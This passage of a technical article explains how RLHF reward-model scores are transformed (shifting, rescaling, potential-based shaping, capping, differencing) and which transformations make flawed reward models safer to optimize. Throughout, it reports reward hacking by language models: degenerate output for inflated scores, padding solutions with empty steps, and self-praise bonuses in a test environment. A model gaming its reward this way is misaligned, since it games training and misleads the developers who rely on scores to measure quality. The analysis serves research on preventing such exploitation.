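# Which transformations of a flawed reward model make it safer to optimize

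## How a reward model is used, and how its errors are exploited

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. To train it, developers have people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the network learns to predict their choices. The reward model then replaces them during the language model's training, because people could not score every answer the language model produces. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train models that summarize Reddit posts, and human readers preferred a fairly small model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chat model, alongside training on tasks with checkable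 answers (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

The reward model's score is never exactly right, and training is a search for high scores. Some answers score high because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them, and the search favors both. Exploitation, or reward hacking, means raising the score through the reward model's errors while the quality that the score should measure (the true reward) stays the same or falls. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports a crude case in which a model being trained to summarize court rulings soon earned inflated rewards by producing runs of empty lines, random characters and incomplete word endings.

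One remedy is to build a better reward model. Another, which takes less work, is to keep the reward model and change its scores before the training algorithm uses them, by subtracting something from them, rescaling them, capping them, or keeping only their order. Whether any of these changes makes a flawed reward model safer to optimize depends on what the scores mean and what kind of mistakes it makes.

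### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r is the score. If the scores are equal, each answer is equally likely to win. An answer with a 1-point lead wins about 73% of comparisons, and one with a 4-point lead wins about 98%.

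To fit r, developers usually take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and adjust the weights until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For a pair in which the labeler preferred y_w to y_l, the quantity to minimize is −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ). This amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, and the description makes it easy to see what the data leave open. Take any function C(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the answer, and add it to every score. It cancels:

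( r(x,y₁) + C(x) ) − ( r(x,y₂) + C(x) ) = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)

Adding a function of the prompt, C(x), to the reward leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The loss is therefore unchanged too, and no number of comparisons can favor one choice of C(x) over another. A recent review, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), describes the scores as identifiable only up to an additive constant. A reward model compares only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) accordingly calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt.

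A score of 6 on one prompt therefore need not mark a better answer than a 2 on another. Developers often fix the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, but that is a single constant for the whole dataset and does not determine C(x) for each prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that C(x) matters once the scores are transformed nonlinearly. Suppose a developer caps all scores at 3. The cap may not change any scores on a prompt where C(x) is −5, but it may give good and bad answers the same score on a prompt where C(x) is +5.

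The data pin down the differences better than the level, but a difference measures something narrower than quality, namely how reliably people prefer one answer to the other. If every labeler prefers the version without the typo, the fitted gap will be large although the improvement is small. In principle the gap has no limit: for a pair that always gets the same label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and only the other data or an early end to training holds it back. (The usual practice, according to Lambert, is a single pass over the comparisons, to avoid overfitting.)

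The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, that one number can express them, and that the labeler's identity doesn't matter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and says they often fail in practice. The score is also pure extrapolation for answers unlike any in the comparison data. This weakness probably matters most for exploitation, because optimization moves the language model toward answers it seldom gave when people made the comparisons.

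### From scores to a trained policy

The language model in training is the policy, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. It starts out as a copy of a reference policy π₀, typically a model that has already learned to follow instructions. The standard objective is the expected score minus a charge for moving away from the reference:

maximize E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

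The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favors answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use the penalty as of 2026.

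This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Replace π₀ · exp(r/β) by Z · π*, and the objective turns into

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s for problems with KL penalties. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

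The odds of one answer against another under the solution π* are their odds under π₀ multiplied by exp(score difference / β). A lead of β points multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a lead of 5β by about 148. Large scores therefore count disproportionately, which causes most of the problems.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it for a real language model, and training approaches the optimum by sampling. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO raises the probability of sampled outputs that did better than expected and lowers that of the others, with a clip that removes the incentive to move any probability very far in one update. A second network, called the critic or value function, predicts the result. The difference between the actual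 result and this prediction is the advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update.

A PPO run may stop well short of π*, the policy that maximizes the objective. Rafailov and colleagues compared PPO with their own method, which fits the policy directly to the comparisons, in a test where a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. PPO earned less reward at the same KL divergence, even when it could use the true reward.

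### Scale errors and order errors

A reward model makes a scale error when it ranks the answers to a prompt correctly but gets the sizes of the differences between them wrong. It makes an order error when it scores a worse answer above a better one. How much harm optimization can do depends on which kind of error the model makes.

If a prompt has only scale errors, the score rises whenever the true reward rises, and so does the factor exp(r/β). The optimal policy therefore shifts probability toward better answers, and its mean true reward cannot fall below that of the reference policy. (The change in mean true reward is the covariance between the true reward and exp(r/β), divided by a positive number, and that covariance cannot be negative because the two rise together.) *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses the simplest case, a score equal to the true reward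 plus a constant, to show that a numerically wrong score can be harmless. But an exaggerated gap drives the policy onto one answer and far from the reference for a small improvement, and an understated gap leaves a real improvement mostly unused.

Order errors carry no such guarantee. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true order of preference. This definition suits methods that consider only which answer scores highest. But it omits the size of the errors, which matters under a KL penalty because it determines how much they shift the policy's probabilities.

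In practice, the same bias can cause both kinds of error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias plus noise. A bias that is equal for all answers to a prompt is another C(x). A bias that favors only some answers distorts the scale when it is smaller than the quality gap it works against, and reverses the order when it is larger. For example, a bonus for a confident tone can be a scale error between a good answer and a terrible one, and an order error between two answers of nearly equal quality.

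### How experiments detect exploitation

True reward is not observable, so experimenters approximate it with a judge that takes no part in training. The judge compares the trained policy's answers with a fixed alternative, often the reference policy's answers, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which it prefers the trained policy's answer. If the reward model's score rises while the win rate falls, that is a sign that the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors. The difference between the two measures is not a suitable substitute, because it changes with the score's units and zero point, as Wahi notes, and the zero point is arbitrary for every prompt.

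Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model with a range of KL weights, then asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse. Under the strongest optimization, the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

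An exploit can raise a score without lowering quality. Wahi describes a production system, built to identify defects, in which an automated change to a prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the quality of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The change had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Most recent experiments replace human judges with another model, which raises the question of how independent that model is of the reward model used in training. In the 2024 experiments on transformed rewards, Wang and colleagues trained against a reward model of 220 million parameters. They judged the results with a much larger reward model fitted to the same preference dataset, and also by asking a general-purpose language model which answer was better. The larger reward model can reveal mistakes peculiar to the small one but tends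 to share any that come from the labels, so the general-purpose model is a useful check. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a large vision-language model only at evaluation time. This judge is given the image, the question and a reference response, and rates the answers from before and after training on a scale of 0 to 10.

CHERRL, a test environment by Wang, Hao and colleagues, deliberately adds a known error to the reward. One judge gives a clean score, a second judge checks for a chosen feature such as self-praise, and the policy trains on the clean score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the feature appears. This lets the experimenters track the clean score separately. In six of eight settings, the training score kept rising while the clean score stalled or dropped. The self-praise bonus did the most damage on health questions, where the model scored 36.1 on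 HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after the same training without the bonus and 42.8 before training. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where a language model compares answers in pairs, the scores of several exploiting models barely fell. The experimenters suspect that the pairwise judge has some of the same biases. A steady win rate from a single judge is therefore weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, though a falling one is good evidence that something has.

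### Four answers to one prompt

Most of the problem appears in a small example with one prompt and four possible answers, A, B, C and D. The reward model scores the first three exactly right but gives the highest score to D, the worst answer.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Model score | Optimal probability at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.39 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
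| C | 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.01 | −1 | 6 | 0.58 |

This reward model would look excellent on an ordinary accuracy test. Only about 3% of pairs of different answers drawn from the reference policy include D, and the model ranks the other 97% correctly. Human comparisons from the same source would also include few examples of D, so they would provide little data for correcting the model's error.

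With β = 1, the formula multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of its score, which gives 0.40 for A, 1.06 for B, 1.48 for C and 4.03 for D, for a total of 6.97. Dividing by that total gives D a probability of 58%. The mean model score rises from 0.85 to 4.05, while the mean true reward falls from 0.78 to about 0. A judge who always chose the truly better answer, and split ties evenly, would prefer the trained policy's answer to the reference policy's only 30% of the time. If the reward model had correctly scored D at −1, the same optimization would have raised the mean true reward to 1.36 and reduced D's probability to about 0.1%.

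The KL penalty was supposed to prevent this, but it fails because it grows only with the logarithm of rarity. D is 20 times rarer than C under the reference policy, so the penalty sets it back by β · log 20, or about 3 points of score, relative to C. D scores 4 points higher than C, so it still becomes more likely than C. An exploit 100 times rarer than D would need a score only 4.6 points higher than D's to reach the same odds against C.

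A heavier penalty helps a little. With β = 3, D's share drops to 5% and the mean true reward is 0.89, slightly better than before training. But the policy has barely moved toward C, and no other value of β does noticeably better. With β = 0.5, D's share is 99%.

These figures describe the exact optimum, but a real run would first have to sample D. If it samples eight answers each time it visits the prompt, it has about an 8% chance of seeing D per visit. Two of the eight CHERRL settings showed no exploitation, and this kind of rarity may be why. Wang, Hao and colleagues offer that explanation only as a hypothesis and expect that longer training might change the result.

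A useful transformation would take probability away from D while keeping B and C ahead of A. Which changes to the scores 0, 1, 2 and 6 do that, and what harm do the same changes do on another prompt, where the answer scored 6 really is that good?

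## Adding constants, rescaling and potential-based shaping: what the invariance theorems protect

Adding 10 to each of the scores 0, 1, 2 and 6 has no effect on the optimal policy. Every factor exp(r/β) grows by the same multiple, exp(10/β), and so does the total Z(x), so the multiple cancels. It cancels just as well if the added amount C(x) differs from prompt to prompt:

π₀(y|x) · exp( (r(x,y) + C(x)) / β ) / ( Z(x) · exp( C(x)/β ) ) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

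Answer D, the overrated one, keeps its 58%. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores therefore does no harm under this objective, provided nobody applies a nonlinear function to the scores afterward. Centering the scores to remove the constant may make training less noisy, but it doesn't reduce D's share at the optimum, because the constant cancels anyway.

The constant has to be added once per answer, not once per token (a word fragment). A bonus of 0.01 per token would give a 500-token answer 4 points more than a 100-token answer. At β = 1, that lead multiplies the odds of the longer answer relative to the shorter one by about 55, which would push the policy strongly toward long answers.

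### Rescaling the scores is a choice of β

Multiplying every score by a positive number k does change the optimal policy, but only in a way that β could have changed it:

exp( k · r(x,y) / β ) = exp( r(x,y) / (β/k) )

Halving the scores is the same as doubling β. The table applies several multipliers to the four answers, with β held at 1. Its last column shows how much value the same change loses on a prompt where the answer scored 6 really is worth 6.

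| Scores multiplied by | Same as β = | Probability of D | Mean true reward if D is worth −1 | Mean true reward if D is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 99% | −0.98 | 5.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 58% | 0.00 | 4.05 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 11% | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 5% | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| 0 (no training) | ∞ | 1% | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Halving the scores cuts D from 58% to 11% and raises the mean true reward from about zero to 0.86 by making the policy optimize less. Because the multiplier is the same for both prompts, it also reduces the gain where D is good, from 4.05 to 1.64.

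Rescaling also produces no policy that changing β could not already produce. As β goes from very large to very small, the optimal policy moves along a path, and multiplying the scores by k only changes which β gives each policy on that path. An experiment that compares two reward scales at the same β therefore compares only two strengths of optimization. A transformation deserves credit only if it beats the original scores when their β is well chosen, or when both are compared at the same KL divergence from the reference policy.

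All this assumes the same multiplier for every prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores uses a different multiplier for each prompt, which amounts to using a different β for each.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

So far, the reward has come only once, for a finished answer. That single score gives little indication of which steps helped, so developers often want to reward steps along the way. Adding those rewards is another kind of transformation.

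The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. An agent in state s takes action a, arrives in state s′ and receives a reward R(s,a,s′). The return is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by γ^t, where t is the number of steps ahead and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy's value is its expected return. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token or the next step of a solution.

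In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider with an extra reward for driving toward a goal and no penalty for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a toy version in which every move costs 1 point, reaching the goal pays 100, and each move toward the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move forward then gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever collects more than one that reaches the goal.

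The cure in the toy version is to charge 3 points for every move away from the goal. In general, one gives each state a number Φ(s), the potential, and adds to the reward of each step the discounted change in it:

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road and no discounting, a step forward adds 3 to the reward and a step back subtracts 3. These cancel over a round trip, so the trip is a net loss again.

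To see why this is safe in general, add up the shaping rewards along a path of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so these terms cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. The agent does not choose its starting state, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the last potential contributes nothing, shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

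Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this and also a converse. In one direction, adding F to any reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the environment. In the other, any additive step reward that is not a discounted difference of potentials can make a suboptimal policy optimal, unless one assumes something more about the environment. (The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the safe direction back to Porteus in 1975.)

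The idea behind the converse is that if F has some other form, two paths from the same start have different total bonuses, say 5 and 3. In a task where the agent can choose between these paths and the one with the smaller bonus is truly better by 1 point, adding F makes the worse path look better, by 5 to 4. The 1999 proof assumed that any state might follow any other. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, assumed only that wherever two different next states are possible, the agent has different actions that can lead to them.

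Klassen's slides give a second proof, which works state by state. Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q gives the equation for the shaped task, so the new value is Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the ranking of actions does not change. The same identity holds for the value of any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. The advantage, which is an action's value minus the state's average value, is also unchanged because Φ(s) cancels.

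### The conditions, and what they mean for text

The guarantee depends on the term γ^T Φ(s_T) at the end of the path. In a task that never ends, this term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that does end, the usual rule is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) does. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) credits Grześ with showing in 2017 that a learner whose shaping breaks this rule converges to a different solution. A neural network used as the potential will not output zero at terminal states by itself, so the developer has to set those values to zero.

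The potential must also depend on the state and not on the action. If it varied with the action, so would the amount subtracted from Q, and the ranking of actions could change. However, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change during training, provided that the potential value added on arriving in a state is the same one subtracted on leaving it. A reward model that developers retrain midway could therefore still serve as a potential, but if they recomputed only one half of a stored difference with the newer model, the values would no longer cancel.

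Undiscounted shaping is often explained in terms of loops. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024), for instance, start from the requirement that shaping rewards around any closed loop add up to zero. A text only grows while the model writes it, so it never returns to an earlier state. Because there are no loops, whether shaping preserves the optimal policy depends only on the terminal condition.

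Without discounting, the theorem reduces to a simple condition for text. Step rewards are potential-based shaping exactly when they add up to the same total for every complete answer to a given prompt x. If they do, call the total C(x) and define the potential Φ as the step rewards collected so far minus C(x). Φ is then zero for every finished answer, and its changes are the step rewards. Conversely, if a potential is zero for every finished answer, its changes always add up to −Φ(x), which depends only on the prompt. Potential-based shaping therefore adds the same constant to the total reward of every complete answer to a prompt, and it leaves the KL-penalized optimum unchanged for the same reason that adding C(x) directly does.

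### Which changes preserve what

We might want a change to the reward function to preserve more than the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which changes preserve each of a range of objects computed from the reward function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) does the same for the ordering of policies by value. The table gives the main results, leaving aside rewards for transitions that never happen.

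| What stays the same | Changes to the reward that keep it |
|---|---|
| The return of every path | Potential shaping with zero potential in every initial state |
| The ordering of all policies | Potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, redistribution |
| The best policy under an entropy bonus of fixed weight | Potential shaping and redistribution, without rescaling |
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |

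Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. It matters in games of chance, where the same action can have different outcomes. In text generation, appending a given token to a given text always produces the same result, so there is nothing to redistribute.

The entropy bonus rewards a policy for varying its choices, and is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a reference policy that picks every action equally often. Rescaling is missing from that row because it changes the balance between reward and bonus. The exchange between k and β is a specific case of this.

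The row for optimal policies covers a very large class of transformations. For example, replacing the scores 0, 1, 2 and 6 with 2, 1, 0 and 6 reverses the order of A, B and C, but the unpenalized optimum is still to answer D. A guarantee that covers only the optimum does not cover the policies that training passes through before reaching it, and real training often stops early. Skalse and Farrugia-Roberts's group suggested that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering, because practical algorithms may not find a global optimum.

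A transformation can keep every answer in order and still change the ordering of policies, because policies can randomize and their mean scores depend on the sizes of the scores. For example, a policy that always gives answer B has a mean score of 1, and one that gives C 60% of the time and A 40% of the time has a mean of 1.2. Taking the square root of each score keeps the four answers in order, but the means become 1 and 0.85, so the first policy now ranks higher. For whole answers to one prompt, only affine transformations preserve the whole ordering of policies. Any curve or cap that bends the scores changes it, and whether that helps depends on whether the original ordering was worth keeping.

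### The exploit is part of what the theorems preserve

The optimal policy under a flawed reward model is often not a good one. If that policy gives answer D, a transformation that preserves the optimal policy also preserves D. The invariance theorems compare the shaped reward with the original reward, and they hold whether or not the original reward is related to quality.

In ordinary RLHF, the flawed reward model is the base reward to which any shaping term is added. Bahrpeyma's review distinguishes shaping, which adds a term to a task reward, from replacement, which substitutes a learned reward for it. RLHF is a form of replacement, and according to the review, invariance with respect to the original task is then undefined unless a specific link between the two rewards is proved. Adding a well-constructed potential to the reward model's score does not establish that link.

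The theorem offers protection when the flawed model supplies only the potential and the base reward is one the developer trusts, such as a check of the final answer to a mathematics problem. Suppose the policy writes each of the four answers in two stages, a draft and an ending. The flawed model scores the drafts 0, 1, 2 and 6, and a checker gives the true reward at the end. There is no discounting, and the potential is zero for the bare prompt and for every finished answer.

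| Answer | Checker's reward | Model's score of the draft | Total if the score is a plain bonus | Shaped reward for the draft | Shaped reward for the ending | Total with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | −1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | −7 | −1 |

If the model's score is added as a plain bonus, its error gives D the highest total. Shaping instead gives the policy the 6 points early and subtracts them at the end, so D has the lowest total and C the highest. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives D a probability of about 0.1%, the same as if the model had never made the mistake. The size of the error doesn't affect this, so D's total would still be −1 if the model had scored its draft at 600.

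This protection depends on resetting the potential when the answer is finished. If the developer forgets to do this and the finished answer keeps its draft's score, the totals go back to 0, 2, 4 and 5, and D has the highest total. The same problem arises when the rewards are differences between successive scores from a process reward model. These differences add up to the last score minus the first, so an inflated last score directly inflates the return.

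This arrangement needs a trustworthy reward for the complete answer, which open-ended chat usually lacks. Where such a reward exists, the flawed model adds only guidance. A test suite that the policy can fool is itself a flawed base reward, and potential-based shaping would preserve any exploit that is optimal under it.

### Unhackable rewards

Without a trusted base, one might still hope for a transformed score that is imperfect but safe, in the sense that raising it never lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this hope precise. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the values of a policy under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

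J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Unhackable pairs are easy to find if one of the rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or if the two are equivalent, meaning that they order all policies identically. Neither case is of much use, because a trivial reward gives no basis for preferring one policy to another, and an equivalent reward has no errors that change the ordering of policies.

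Skalse, Howe and their colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards that are unhackable and not trivial must be equivalent.

The case of a single prompt shows why. A policy's value is then its expected reward, which is linear in the answer probabilities, so policies of equal value form a flat slice through the space of all policies. If the slices of the two rewards are not parallel, some small shift of probability raises one value and lowers the other. If they are parallel, each reward is an affine function of the other, and the pair is either equivalent or exactly opposed. For tasks with many steps, the proof replaces the answer probabilities with discounted counts of how often the policy takes each action in each state. It must also show that small changes in the policy can move these counts in every direction.

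Even a model that ranks every answer correctly can fail this standard. Let A, B and C be worth 0, 1 and 2, and let a model score them 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always answers B has a true reward of 1 and a model score of 1. A policy that answers C 40% of the time and A 60% of the time has a true reward of 0.8 and a model score of 1.2. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the model score but lowers the true reward, so the pair of reward functions is hackable, although the model has made only a scale error. This is compatible with the earlier result that a model with only scale errors cannot make the KL-penalized optimum worse than the reference policy. That result covers only the move from the reference policy to the optimum, while a pair is hackable if such a harmful switch exists between any two policies.

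Together, the theorem and the classification of orderings limit what any transformation of a flawed score can achieve. For whole answers, a nontrivial score is unhackable over all policies only if it equals the true reward times a positive constant, plus some C(x). A strictly increasing transformation cannot produce such a score from a model with order errors, because it preserves those errors. It could in principle do so from a model with only scale errors, but the developer would already need to know the true reward to choose the right transformation.

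Considering only sensible policies does not automatically help. The theorem still holds for the set of policies that come within some margin of the best proxy value, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both sets still allow every action probability to vary a little. The theorem fails for finite sets of policies. For any reward and any finite set whose policies do not all behave alike, there is a second, nontrivial reward that is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it.

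Skalse, Howe and their colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose cleaning each room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever it scores one choice of rooms above another, the true value of that choice is at least as high. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together. So a reward can leave out details as long as the omitted details together are never worth more than a single included one.

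The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns a true reward of 1.5 but a proxy reward of only 0.5, so switching from that policy to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Language models that sample their answers also act at random. However, the theorem does not apply to them directly, because the policies that a network with a fixed number of weights can represent are too thin a subset of all policies. The results for infinite sets of this kind are incomplete, but some of these sets allow unhackable pairs and others do not.

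The definition also has a weakness that its inventors acknowledge. It counts a policy with a low score and a high true reward as evidence of hackability just as much as the reverse, although training on the score would rarely find such a policy. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A score can therefore count as hackable even when training on it is unlikely to lead to hacking. The theorem does rule out a guarantee against hacking based on the reward function alone. Skalse, Howe and their colleagues conclude that in practice one has to limit the policies or limit the optimization, which is what a KL penalty and early stopping try to do.

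### Shaping changes the route

Rewards with the same optimal policy can still produce very different policies after finite training, and people use shaping to speed up training. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, the expected return from each state under the best policy. With this potential, the shaped reward equals, on average, the advantage of the action taken, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would choose correctly. Ng and colleagues tested rough approximations of this function in a grid world where each move earned a reward of −1 and went as intended with probability 0.8. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, an estimate of the remaining return.

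A bad potential has the opposite effect. In the two-stage example, the draft of D earns 6 points immediately and the penalty of 7 comes later. A training algorithm that credits each step with all the reward that follows it uses the total of −1. For such an algorithm, undiscounted shaping only subtracts Φ(s) from the return counted from state s, which changes the noise in the updates but not their average direction. But many algorithms save effort by counting only the next few rewards and using a critic to estimate the rest. Until the critic's estimates account for the later penalty, these algorithms reinforce the draft of D.

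Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes this effect exactly for learners that keep a table of action values. A learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial table has the potential added, and under a broad class of policies the two behave identically. A flawed reward model used as a potential therefore acts as a mistaken initial estimate of the action values. Enough experience corrects it, but if training stops early, the policy may still prefer the answers that the reward model overrated.

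With neural networks, changes that should make no difference in theory sometimes do. Bahrpeyma's review describes a 2025 experiment in which Müller and Kudenko added a constant to the potential function. In theory this shifts every return by the same amount, yet it measurably improved learning. The review also describes work by Forbes and colleagues on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. They found that training with exploration bonuses did no better than training without them once the bonuses were converted into potential-based form to preserve the optimal policy.

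## Step-by-step rewards in mathematics training: capping and differencing

A program can check the final answer to most mathematics problems, so mathematics training has the trusted base reward that open-ended chat lacks. Developers have also tried rewarding the intermediate steps with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added these scores to the reward from the answer check as a plain bonus, without the potential-based form that would have made them cancel.

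They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. A correct final answer earned 5 points, each step earned its score from the process reward model (at most 1), and the KL weight was 0.1. The solutions grew longer and broke up into many short steps, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. One sample, answering a question about the tenth term of a number sequence, began with steps such as "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97), and later included steps such as "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13). Its return was 146.42, which takes at least 142 steps even with a correct final answer.

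The process reward model scored the one-word steps far below the others but still above zero, and the policy could write any number of them. The high scores for the empty opening steps probably come from the labels. To label a step, Gao and colleagues had a larger model write eight continuations from that point and counted the step as correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. "Understand pattern" leaves a problem as solvable as it was before, so it counts as correct. The score measures whether a solution can still reach the right answer, so a step can score well without contributing anything.

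### A constant per step pays for length

Like a bonus per token, a constant c added to every step's score does not cancel between solutions of different lengths. It adds K·c to the total of a solution with K steps, so a positive c rewards length and a negative c penalizes it. The zero point of the scores therefore affects whether padding raises the total, although it is a harmless convention when whole answers are scored. Ten filler steps at 0.13 each add 1.3 points, which at β = 0.1 multiplies a solution's odds, relative to the reference policy, by about 440,000. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly notes that repeated per-step bonuses can favor longer attempts in any task that the agent can end.

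Gao and colleagues' first remedy, Clip, moves the zero point and caps the scores. With a threshold η, each step earns

min( r_k − η, 0 )

If η is well chosen, most steps get a reward of 0 and only low-scoring steps get a negative reward. The table applies this rule to the scores of the sample's first five steps, with an illustrative η of 0.9. It then adds either three filler steps scoring 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13, or ten empty steps scoring 0.98 each.

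| Solution | Plain sum | Cap at 0.9 only | Subtract 0.9 only | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 4.78 | 4.50 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.98 |
| With three low-scoring fillers | 5.23 | 4.95 | −1.97 | −2.25 | 0.98 |
| With ten high-scoring fillers | 14.58 | 13.50 | 1.08 | 0 | 0.98 |

Clip needs both the cap and the subtraction. A cap alone still lets each extra step add as much as 0.9 to the total reward, and subtracting 0.9 without a cap still rewards any step that scores above 0.9. Gao and colleagues tested a fixed penalty per step on artificially padded solutions, and the padded versions could still get more reward than the originals. Even with both operations, Clip gives high-scoring filler zero reward instead of a penalty.

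The other remedy, Delta, replaces each score with a difference between neighbors. Step k earns r_k − r_(k+1), the next-to-last step earns its own score r_(K−1), and the last step earns nothing from the process reward model, because the correctness reward already covers it. The sum telescopes:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_(K−2) − r_(K−1)) + r_(K−1) = r₁

The total reward for a solution is then the first step's score plus the reward for correctness, however many steps it has.

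### How Delta differs from exact shaping

Unlike exact potential-based shaping, Delta does not add the same total to every complete answer to a question, because r₁ depends on the first step, which the policy chooses. This causes a small distortion. Suppose one opening leads to a correct answer 70% of the time and another 60% of the time. At 5 points per correct answer, the better opening is worth 0.5 points more, so the policy will prefer the worse one if the process reward model overrates it by more than that.

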